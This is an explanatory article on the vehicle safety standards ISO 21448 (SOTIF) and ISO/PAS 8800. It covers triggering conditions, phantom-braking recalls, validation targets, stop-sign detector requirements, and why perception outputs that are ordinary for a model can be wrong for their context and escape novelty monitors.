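# ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and AI triggering conditions: when a driving model's ordinary output is wrong for its context

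## What does ISO 21448 cover, and what is a triggering condition?

ISO 21448 is an international standard on vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, and engineers use the abbreviation SOTIF for both the standard and its subject. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and software for a correct picture of the surroundings, from automatic emergency braking to cars that drive themselves anywhere. ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is an incomplete specification or a limit of technical performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

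ISO gives the example of a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking (AEB) system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle in front and brakes hard, even though every part of the car is in working order. Real cars have done something similar. Nissan recalled 90,792 Rogue and Qashqai crossovers in Canada over needless braking, and the Center for Auto Safety's *Nissan Canada recalls 90,000 Rogues over unintended braking* relays Transport Canada's warning that a metal structure such as a railroad crossing or an overhead sign could set off the system. In an owner's complaint reproduced by the Center, a US consumer organisation, a driver from Canton, Michigan, said a 2017 Rogue had twice braked by itself on a road leading under a bridge (Center for Auto Safety, 2019). The owner said that after the second occasion, Nissan's engineers replied that the system had worked as intended. The engineers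 may well have been right, and ISO 21448 addresses this kind of case, in which a system works as intended but still behaves unsafely.

### Faults and insufficiencies

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the risk from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. The malfunction can be random, as when a chip fails, or systematic, as when a programmer's error makes the software depart from its requirements. ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448 addresses whether that assumption holds. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they call for different measures. For example, a self-test can detect a failed sensor but not a misread sign, because the software that misread the sign was working as designed.

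ISO 21448 covers all driving automation from Level 1, where the system shares the driving with a person, to Level 5, where it drives anywhere without one. It excludes cyberattacks, injuries from the sensor itself (such as eye damage from a laser beam), deliberate abuse, and functions such as airbags and stability control for which the industry already has trusted test methods. The standard also applies to learned software. ISO lists three typical causes of problems: a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly, a lack of robustness when sensor inputs or conditions vary, and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. It adds that these causes matter particularly for machine learning, and its table of hazard causes has a separate row for the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

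### Scenes, scenarios and two kinds of insufficiency

Engineers commonly divide a driving system into three stages. Sensing turns camera, radar and other signals into a picture of the surroundings, planning decides what the vehicle should do, and acting carries out the decision through the brakes, steering and motor. The standard's testing clauses follow this sense-plan-act model, covering sensing, planning algorithms and actuation in turn, then the whole system. The stages overlap, though. In the standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), decision algorithms appear in every part of the chain, including classification (such as labeling an object "vehicle") and the merging of sensor data.

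A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developer specifies it should function, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. Within that domain, the vehicle encounters scenes and scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road, weather, objects and people, and the relationships among them. A scenario links several scenes over time through actions and events, such as a traffic light turning green. ISO notes that only a simulation can contain a complete scene. On a real road, both the car and a human driver have a partial and possibly mistaken version of it.

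An insufficiency of specification is a gap or weakness in what the developers asked for. ISO's examples are a cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance leaves the car too close to the one in front, and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology itself, such as a sensor's range or the available computing power. Developers may not yet know about an insufficiency of either kind.

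A poor specification and a performance limitation can be hard to tell apart in practice. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because they could brake suddenly and earlier than drivers expected. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which Hyundai submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the cause was camera software "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes, and the remedy was to retune it. The report does not use SOTIF vocabulary, but the tuning could be described as a poor specification of when to brake. The camera and its software may also have been unable to distinguish a near miss from a crash well enough to allow a better setting.

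### From triggering condition to harm

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency and so starts a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO places it first in a chain of cause and effect, and the emergency-braking example includes every step.

| Link | Meaning | Emergency-braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Condition of the scenario that activates the weakness | The circumstance that makes the system misread this sign |
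| Functional insufficiency | Gap in the specification or limit of performance | Low accuracy in telling signs from vehicles |
| Output insufficiency | Inadequate output of one element | The detector reports a vehicle ahead |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole vehicle then does | The car brakes hard on a highway |
| Hazard | Potential source of harm | Unintended deceleration |
| Harm | Injury to people | A following car hits the rear and someone is hurt |

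ISO places the triggering condition in "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification", not in the sign itself. The car passes nearly all highway signs without incident, so something else has to be present, perhaps a low sun or a crest that puts the sign straight ahead. ISO does not specify the circumstance, and it allows for several conditions that build up gradually. A condition counts only as a potential triggering condition until someone has established that it can start the reaction. Similarly, in the Nissan case, most overpasses evidently did not cause needless braking. Nissan, in its *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Update Notification Letter* (2019), attributed the braking to rare instances in "unique roadway environments", among them certain types of railroad crossings and metal overpasses.

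The later links depend on who else is on the road. A rear-end collision requires a following driver who cannot brake in time, so the same kind of behaviour can have very different results. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry, covering 695,000 Tesla cars, into sudden slowing under cruise control or driver assistance with nothing ahead. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The agency identified no collisions and cited the low demonstrated hazard, but noted that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed. Results were worse for Daimler trucks whose systems may misidentify an object and command a stop. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) reviewed 347 reports about these trucks, of which 24 involved a crash,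 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

Engineers can break the chain at more than one point. In ISO's 2019 worked example of a radar-based braking system, a manhole cover, a tunnel or a beverage can returns an echo that looks like an obstacle. The remedy is to limit how hard or how long the system may brake, which gives the car behind a better chance of stopping even though the false detections continue.

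Whether one weak element is enough to cause hazardous behaviour depends on the architecture. If the car brakes on a false radar detection alone, the radar has a single-point functional insufficiency. If the car brakes only when radar and camera agree, each has a multiple-point insufficiency, which causes hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness in the other. The 2019 text illustrates the benefit of a second element with the example of a skateboarder. The detection algorithm recognises a pedestrian, then rejects the object because no pedestrian moves that fast, but a separate collision-mitigation system with its own sensing and processing applies the brakes. The Tesla inquiry may show the effect of removing an element. NHTSA found that some behaviour in the company's data aligned with its mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone, though the agency did not conclude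 that the change caused the braking.

### What a trained model puts out

The element that misreads the sign is often a trained model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit example data. Nobody writes the rule for telling a sign from a van by hand. Given a camera image, a typical classifier scores each possible answer and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one, for example 0.93 for "vehicle", 0.06 for "sign" and 0.01 for "nothing there". These probabilities are the model's output distribution for that input. (A planning model may have a distribution over possible paths instead.) A model probability of 0.93 does not guarantee that 93 out of 100 such objects are vehicles, but the rest of the system usually acts on the most probable answer, or on any answer above a threshold. An output is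 ordinary if the model commonly gives it for inputs of that kind, and "vehicle" is one of the most ordinary outputs of a highway detector.

The 2019 text gives a simple model of emergency braking in which the system brakes when three conditions hold at once: the probability that an object exists is above one threshold, the probability of colliding with it is above another, and the time left before the collision is below a third threshold. A sign that the detector confidently mistakes for a vehicle passes the first test just as a real vehicle would. ISO therefore asks designers to consider limitations that lead a subsystem to report wrong values with high confidence, since the design may already discard low-confidence ones. In both editions, the definition of a triggering condition does not depend on how usual the resulting output is for the model, so it covers ordinary outputs that are wrong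 for their context as well as rare ones.

### Misuse

Reasonably foreseeable direct misuse is also a potential triggering condition, because it can itself cause the hazardous behaviour. Direct misuse means using the function in a way its maker did not intend. ISO's example is a driver who switches on a highway function in a town, where the car does not react to a stop sign.

ISO 21448 does not count indirect misuse as a triggering condition. If a driver falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 system controls the steering and speed, the system steers no worse, but the driver can no longer correct it. A passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car is moving can only make an accident more severe.

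ISO illustrates both ideas with a highway assistant that has a camera watching the driver. One triggering condition activates a weakness in how the system senses the road, and the car takes a wrong path. Another activates a weakness in the driver camera, which fails to detect that the driver is inattentive. Harm can occur only if both conditions coincide with the driver's inattention. This is why ISO's full definition also includes conditions that contribute to an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse.

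### The four scenario areas

SOTIF work sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the areas as follows:

- Area 1: known, not hazardous
- Area 2: known, hazardous
- Area 3: unknown, hazardous
- Area 4: unknown, not hazardous

The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. In ISO's 2019 account, developers shrink Area 2 by improving the function or restricting its use, which moves scenarios into Area 1. They shrink Area 3 by finding the hazardous scenarios in it. Each one they find moves into Area 2, so a successful search at first lengthens the list of known problems.

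Area 2 need not end up empty. In the radar example, the developers deal with every known trigger except a moving beverage can, which they accept because one is very unlikely to appear in front of the car. But rarity across the whole fleet is not always enough. ISO's 2019 text adds the condition that no scenario be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle, and gives the example of a structure that always makes the system brake excessively. Such a structure would barely affect the average over a million cars, but someone who drives past it to work would experience the excessive braking every day.

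### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

Nobody can list what is in Area 3, so the argument about its size has to rely on measurement, using acceptance criteria and validation targets. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk, for instance as a maximum number of incidents per hour. A validation target is a measurable value, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion, and one criterion may need several targets.

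The 2019 specification works through the step from one to the other for false emergency braking. It assumes a system that operates between 5 and 80 km/h, brakes at up to 0.9 g, and should not brake without need for longer than 340 milliseconds. Suppose that $N$ cars each travel $K$ kilometres a year on average, and that $A_v$ rear-end collisions a year happen on roads with speed limit $v$. Then $NK/A_v$ kilometres pass between collisions, a rate that ISO treats as one the public accepts. Only some false activations would end in a collision. A simulation with randomly varied gaps between cars and reaction times estimates that share, $P$. With a safety factor $C_a$, the distance of driving data to collect is

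$$D = P \cdot \frac{C_a N K}{A_v}$$

For example, if there are 10 million kilometres between collisions, one in ten false activations ends in a crash, and the safety factor is 1, then $D$ is 1 million kilometres.

How much would a clean run of that length prove? ISO gives a stopping rule for this as well. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution (they occur independently and at a constant average rate), then to show with confidence $\alpha$ that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$ per kilometre, the vehicles have to cover

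$$\tau = -\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\lambda}$$

kilometres without a single one. For a rate of one false activation per million kilometres, a million clean kilometres give 63% confidence, and 95% takes about three million. ISO admits that such distances can be impractical and lets developers make up part of them in simulation. It also expects them to justify the claim that their test inputs are representative of the conditions in which the function will operate.

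### Editions

The 2019 text, since withdrawn, was a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires. It was meant mainly for emergency systems and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. It used the older term "triggering event", and its definition gave the same road-sign example but did not separate the circumstance from the weakness it activates. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the full standard between January and April 2021. The 2022 edition extended the scope to every level of automation, clarified the hazard model and added a clause on what manufacturers should do once customers are driving the vehicles. Guidance on machine learning has stayed in the annexes. The 2019 text had an annex on off-line training, and the contents list of the draft put to the vote, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*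 (2021), includes an annex section on the implications for machine learning. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers learned models more fully.

A second edition is under way. The German standards body DIN dates its start to 14 October 2025 in its *Road vehicles* project entry. The catalogue entry for the new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows a working draft under study on 3 July 2026, with a scope that repeats the 2022 wording. Committee drafts and votes are still to come, and the 2022 edition remains the published standard.

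## What does ISO/PAS 8800 add for learned models?

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives guidance on safety-related AI systems in vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, as the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 was. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies.

ISO 21448 already included the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope, but it gives little guidance on dealing with them. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither older standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern perception. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to the fact that engineers cannot inspect such a model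 to see whether it meets its requirements, and that its behaviour depends heavily on the quality of its training data. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds that training data take the place of a detailed specification. If example images are the closest thing to a specification of "pedestrian", any kind of pedestrian missing from the images is also missing from the specification, and no document records the omission.

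### What counts as an AI system

ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI system as an item or element that uses one or more AI models. An AI model generates predictions or inferences from input "without being completely defined by human knowledge", as quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025). This definition excludes software that only follows predefined rules. Nolte and colleagues prefer it to the broader definition in the EU's AI Act, which could cover any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules.

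An AI system usually also contains ordinary software, such as a step that resizes camera images before the model receives them. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO 26262 still governs that step, while ISO/PAS 8800 governs the model and the AI system as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers functions that ISO 21448 does not. For example, it covers an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 excludes because the unit does not need to perceive the road.

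### The cause-and-effect chain

Clause 6.7 contains a causal model of how AI systems go wrong. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, quote its core: an AI triggering condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency", an AI error results, and the error of one component can spread through the AI system. A stop-sign detector makes a convenient example. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes one for BSI, the British standards body. The chain could run through it like this:

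1. Low sun shines into the camera as a stop sign comes into view. This is the AI triggering condition.
2. The glare activates a functional insufficiency, because the detector learned from few images with glare.
3. The detector finds no sign in those frames, which is an AI error.
4. The AI system passes the result on to a database of nearby objects, and the sign is missing from it.
5. The decision-making software has no reason to stop, and the vehicle drives through the junction.

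As in ISO 21448, the causal chain can stop before it leads to harm. Hawkins's detector has a pre-processing step that may reject poor-quality images, and the decision software receives many frames of each sign, so missing a sign in a few frames need not cause harm. In Burton's earlier model, which has a similar structure, an erroneous output becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not sufficiently compensate for it.

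The chain in ISO/PAS 8800 includes faults, unlike the one in ISO 21448. Suppose a memory fault corrupts a model parameter that only affects the result for images with strong glare. The same low sun would then activate the fault, and the detector would miss the same sign. An engineer who looked only at the detector's output could not tell the two cases apart, but the memory fault calls for better memory protection and the other case for better training. "AI error" covers both, whereas ISO 21448's "output insufficiency" covers only the case without a fault. Like an output insufficiency, an AI error can be an ordinary label that the model outputs with high confidence.

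### Root causes

Clause 6.7.2 sorts the causes of an insufficiency into classes. In Skoglund and colleagues' account of the safety analysis, the cause may lie in the AI safety requirements, the datasets or the design of the model, and the remedy depends on which it is. For example, a larger dataset will not fix a requirement that omitted something important.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis that identifies AI errors and the faults and insufficiencies behind them. Priyadershi and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, argue that SHAP, the most popular explanation method, cannot provide this analysis. SHAP ranks input features by how much they contributed to the output, but the ranking does not show cause and effect. In one of their examples, SHAP ranked the actual cause, a change in brightness, eighth.

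They favour structural causal models, which draw arrows from causes to effects, but their own test shows that these can miss causes too. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or motion blur. Comparing these with the undisturbed clips showed that all seven disturbances affected the driving model's planned path. The causal model connected only three of them to the path, so a causal diagram can still omit most of the triggering conditions.

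### Refining the input space and restricting errors

Clause 9.5 deals with turning safety requirements into a form that suits machine learning. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image, so Burton expresses a safety requirement as a condition:

$$\forall i \in I:\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input $i$ in the input space $I$, if the assumptions $A$ hold, the output $M(i)$ must satisfy the guarantee $G$. An assumption might be that a pedestrian is within 50 metres and at least half visible, and the guarantee that the system reports a pedestrian there. Since nobody can prove this for all images, Burton replaces it with a probability, which has to reach an acceptance criterion $AC$:

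$$P\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) \ge AC$$

The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in the operational design domain, which developers never know exactly.

Refining the input space (clause 9.5.3) mostly concerns $I$ and $A$. Hawkins distinguishes the semantic input space (the roads, weather and objects the vehicle may encounter) from the syntactic input space (the format, size and resolution of the data reaching the AI system). Developers start with a rough description of both and add detail as they learn which features affect the output. If the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, they have to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then restrict where the function operates or add another sensor.

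Restricting AI output insufficiencies (clause 9.5.4) mostly concerns the guarantees $G$. Burton's examples include a cap on the error rate, a cap on consecutive errors, and an even spread of errors across object types. A guarantee can also require calibrated confidence, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, ISO lists counterfactual analysis under this clause. Developers can use it to find out which conditions produce the errors. For the missed stop sign, they would ask whether the detector would have found it without the glare.

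### One detector, from vehicle to model

Hawkins, of the University of York, follows the stop-sign detector through these steps. The safety analysis of the whole vehicle, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the vehicle will pass in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The engineers then consider the camera's frame rate, how many detections the decision software needs before it acts, and how far the vehicle travels while braking comfortably in poor road conditions. The result is three safety requirements for the detector, which the developers translate into requirements for the model and its data.

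| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector (SR1) | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres |
| Detector (SR2) | Limit detections of stop signs that do not exist on the planned path |
| Detector (SR3) | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
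| Model (MLR1) | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Model (MLR2) | The same precision across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage |
| Data (DR5) | Samples for each viable combination of those conditions |

Mean average precision is a score that combines how many real signs the model finds, how many of its reported signs are real, and how well its boxes fit the signs. A reported box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the box a human labeller drew. Developers can compute this score from labelled images, but they cannot compute missed signs per 1,000 miles that way.

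Each translation can lose part of the requirement's meaning, though. If SR1 is an average over all frames, a detector could satisfy it by finding 19 of 20 signs in every frame and always missing the same one, which would be much more dangerous than missing each sign in one frame out of 20. Burton's cap on successive errors would exclude this. The score in MLR1 loses more, because better-fitting boxes can make up for missed signs. Hawkins acknowledges that developers have to justify why the chosen threshold satisfies all three safety requirements.

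The detector's requirements also include the phrase "on the planned path", which the model's requirements omit. In mean average precision, a correct box around any real stop sign counts as a correct detection, even if the sign faces a side road. The system's decision about whether the sign applies to this vehicle then depends on the sign's estimated position and on the software that interprets it.

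The data requirements are hard to meet even for this small task. Hawkins's list of conditions has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, fewer than one image for each class in each combination, although not every combination can occur. The developers fill some gaps with synthetic images. The images also come from Germany, but the vehicle is for British roads, so the developers have to remove signs that Britain does not use. The model they select keeps its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

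### A missing animal and a misplaced sign

UL, a certification company, illustrates the causal model with an example in which the specification for the training data omits a kind of animal. The dataset therefore contains none, and the detector misses or misclassifies one that walks onto the road. The animal's presence is the triggering condition. The root cause here is easy to describe and, once noticed, fairly easy to address. The developers add the animal to the specification, collect pictures of it and retrain the model.

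Hawkins describes a different problem, in which a sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway. If the system places the sign wrongly, a car staying on the motorway may brake abruptly. The sign is real and the detector has probably learned from thousands like it, so more pictures would mainly improve its ability to recognise something it already recognises. The system needs to relate the sign to the car's lane and route, and a close-up of the sign does not contain that information.

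Whether the detector makes an AI error in such a case is debatable. If it reports the right class at the right position and later software applies the sign to the wrong lane, the detector has met its requirements and the mistake is elsewhere in the system. If the detector is required to report only the signs that apply to the vehicle, the same output is an error. The root cause is then more likely to be the requirements or the design than too few training images, although a model whose input shows enough of the road might learn which signs apply from data labelled for relevance.

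In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) analyse a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, the car is on a similar-looking road close to a motorway. The perception software mistakes this road for the motorway, and the function offers to take over. In a functional-safety analysis, they give this hazard the lowest rating, with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. In a SOTIF analysis, they find that severe injuries are possible and call for further assessment of the risk.

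They then derive AI safety requirements for the software that checks whether the car is within its operational design domain. The software must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and request a safe state if its confidence falls below 0.80. This threshold would not help if the software wrongly placed the car on the motorway with high confidence. Satellite positioning offers better protection because it does not depend on what the road looks like, but the requirements allow position errors of five metres, which could be too large where two roads run side by side.

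Annex G of the 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and on distributional shift, meaning a change in the inputs after training. The unfamiliar animal fits the first section well, but the exit sign fits neither because it looks just as it did in training.

### What the document leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 mainly helps each project build its own safety argument. It does not set detailed product or process requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk, because ISO considers this impossible given the range of AI applications and how quickly AI is changing. The document focuses on machine learning but does not cover the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

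Hazard analysis is also out of scope. ISO leaves it to the two older standards and to documents such as ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving. Nolte and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between the vehicle's safety requirements and those of the AI but gives no specific method for achieving it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO for assuming that someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for each component. According to the paper, this has not happened for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. The BSI use case has the same gap, because Hawkins does not give the permissible number of missed signs, so readers cannot check whether the figure of 95% of frames follows from it.

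*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles. It finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what people want, and judges the methods proposed there incomplete for large language models.

### Revision

According to its catalogue, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800:2024 for revision on 10 February 2026. Two earlier preliminary projects for a multi-part specification had ended without a result. The replacement will be a series of full International Standards, and ISO registered the first part, on definitions and concepts, as a new project on 7 October 2026. In describing the risks the series addresses, the scope of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* replaces the 2024 document's "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" with the simpler "AI errors". The 2024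 edition remains the published text.

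## How can an output be ordinary for the model and still wrong for its context?

When a roadside advertisement includes a picture of a stop sign, a detector trained on stop signs may well report one with high confidence. The car should not stop, even if the likeness is perfect. Hawkins lists an advertising board among the objects that a detector could mistake for a stop sign. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 scenes of this kind built in the driving simulator CARLA, along with others such as a truck carrying traffic lights. The misleading signs and lights made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, including the middle of junctions and a freeway.

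### A definition

Four symbols are enough to define the class of cases to which the advertisement belongs:

- $x$ is the sensor input, such as a camera frame.
- $c$ is the context, meaning everything else about the situation that affects which outputs are safe and correct, whether or not a sensor recorded it.
- $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's output distribution, the probability it assigns to each output $y$ given the input $x$.
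- $A(x,c)$ is the set of admissible outputs, those that are safe and correct for this input in this context.

A case belongs to the class when

$$p(y \mid x) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad y \notin A(x,c)$$

where $\tau$ is the probability above which the rest of the system acts on an output. The context $c$ appears only in the second condition. Two scenes that produce the same input therefore get the same output distribution, even if an output that is right in one is dangerous in the other. The class is not an ISO category.

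As with the motorway exit sign, which outputs are admissible depends on what the detector has to report. If it has to report only signs that apply to the vehicle, "stop sign" is inadmissible for the advertisement. Once that requirement is set, perception has a correct answer, which engineers call ground truth. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that planning has no ground truth. Several paths may be acceptable, so $A(x,c)$ can have many members, and engineers have to judge a plan by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired policy.

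The triggering condition is still a condition of the scene, in this case a lifelike picture of a stop sign facing the road. Such a picture may be unusual, but the definition requires only that the output be one the model commonly gives for such inputs.

| Case | Triggering condition | Input compared with the training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar animal | An animal of a kind missing from the data walks onto the road | Unlike it | Nothing, or the name of another animal |
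| Low sun | Glare hides a stop sign | Like few examples in it | "No sign" |
| Advertisement | A picture of a stop sign faces the road | Familiar parts, unusual arrangement | "Stop sign" |
| Motorway exit | A sign for the exit lane is visible from the main lanes | Like it | The sign's usual label, applied to the wrong lane |

All four outputs can be ordinary, but the inputs differ a great deal. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs has a reasonable chance of flagging the animal case, but the exit case contains little that is unfamiliar.

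Errors of context also tend to last. A few wrong frames need not cause harm, as with the missed stop sign in Hawkins's example. If a detector made independent errors in 5% of frames, the chance of ten wrong frames in a row would be about one in ten trillion. But the advertisement is still there in the next frame, so the detector can easily make the same error in all ten. Waiting for several detections before acting works well against glare and noise, but it gives little protection against errors of context.

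### How training produces such outputs

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which for each example equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. The average over many examples is lowest when $p(y \mid x)$ equals the proportion of inputs like $x$ that carry the label $y$. A perfectly trained model therefore reproduces the frequencies of the labels, and its outputs leave out any distinction that the labels leave out.

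Labels often leave out context. Elhafsi and colleagues note that the labels in BDD100K, a widely used set of driving images, do not separate working traffic lights from those that drivers should disregard. A detector trained on these labels isn't trained to separate them either, and more images labelled in the same way would only make it more confident. Developers sometimes drop a distinction on purpose. Hawkins's dataset had too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the developers merged them into one class to balance the data. This probably does no harm, since a driver slows down for both deer and badgers. Merging real signs with pictures of signs could do harm, because a driver should respond only to the real ones.

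Better labels do not help if the model never receives the decisive context. Hawkins describes sign recognition as two steps, drawing a box around each sign and then classifying the contents. If the box fits tightly around a printed sign, it leaves out the rest of the advertisement. (YOLO, the type of detector Hawkins then uses, processes the whole frame at once, so it could in principle use the surroundings.) Some context never reaches the camera. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of road friction, which affects whether a lapse in braking ends in a collision but does not change the image. They classify friction as a condition for harm, not a triggering condition, because their scheme requires a triggering condition to affect the input. Friction can still determine whether a planned speed is admissible.

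Suppose now that the labels are right and the whole advertisement is in view. The loss may still give the model very little reason to learn the difference. If one stop sign in a thousand is a picture, a model that ignores the surroundings and always gives "real sign" a probability of 0.999 has an average loss of

$$-0.999\ln 0.999 - 0.001\ln 0.001 \approx 0.008$$

A model that distinguishes the two perfectly has a loss of zero, so learning the distinction reduces the loss by only 0.008 per example, and other improvements may reduce it more. Developers can change this by weighting the loss, but they have to find the pictures first. If each picture counts 999 times, the two groups have equal total weight, and the loss for ignoring the surroundings rises to about 0.69. But if the input does not show the advertisement, the weighting does harm, because the model then gives every stop sign a probability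 of 0.5 of being real.

Weighing the harm of each error at the moment of decision does not solve the problem either. Let $m$ be the harm of driving past a real stop sign and $f$ the harm of stopping for a picture of one. If the probability that the sign is real is 0.999, driving on is better only if $0.001f > 0.999m$, so a needless stop would have to be more than 999 times as bad as a missed sign. Stopping for the advertisement is therefore the best decision the car can make with the information it has.

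No label or weight can express a rule that nobody has formulated. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the functionality people intend and the functionality they specify. It attributes the gap partly to the unpredictability of the surroundings and of the system itself, and partly to machines taking over decisions that used to draw on human intuition or ethical judgement. Drivers do not need a rule about advertisements, so the people who write requirements can easily leave one out.

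### A million stop signs

A common safeguard is a novelty score, which is meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data. The system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a fleet records a million scenes with a stop sign, and in 1,000 of them the sign is printed on an advertisement. Suppose also that the score has the same distribution in those 1,000 scenes as in the rest, and that the engineers set the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary scenes.

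| | Scenes | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stop sign | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |
| Printed on an advertisement | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The monitor catches about 50 of the 1,000 advertisements and raises 999 false alarms for each one it catches. A flagged scene is no more likely to contain an advertisement than any other scene. Lowering the threshold does not help, because a threshold low enough to catch half the advertisements also flags half the ordinary scenes.

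This holds for any such score. Let $S$ be the score, and let $G$ equal 1 for an advertisement and 0 for a real sign. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, then for every threshold $t$

$$P(S > t \mid G = 1) = P(S > t \mid G = 0)$$

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate, so the monitor does no better than flagging outputs at random. Any other rule based on the same score, such as flagging a middle range, also fails, because the two distributions are identical and every set of scores has the same probability under both.

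Real distributions are rarely identical, but a small difference gives only a small improvement. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one set of scores. Then

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and 5% false alarms, the monitor catches at most 150 of the 1,000 advertisements.

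Only tests can show whether scores really overlap this much. Elhafsi and colleagues tested two scores on their 16 simulated scenes with a stop sign printed on an advertisement, using thresholds that flagged 5% of frames from normal drives. SCOD, which estimates how unsure a detector is because of its limited training, detected two of the 16 (13%). The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features (the numbers a model computes from an image before it picks a label) lie from those of normal inputs, detected five (31%). On the same drives, the two scores also flagged 11% and 30% of the frames in which no advertisement was visible, so the detection rates were barely higher than the false-alarm rates. Even this small difference came from a count that favoured detection, because one alarm at any time while the advertisement was in view counted as a hit, whereas false alarms were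 counted frame by frame. With only 16 scenes, though, five hits are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 11% and 59%.

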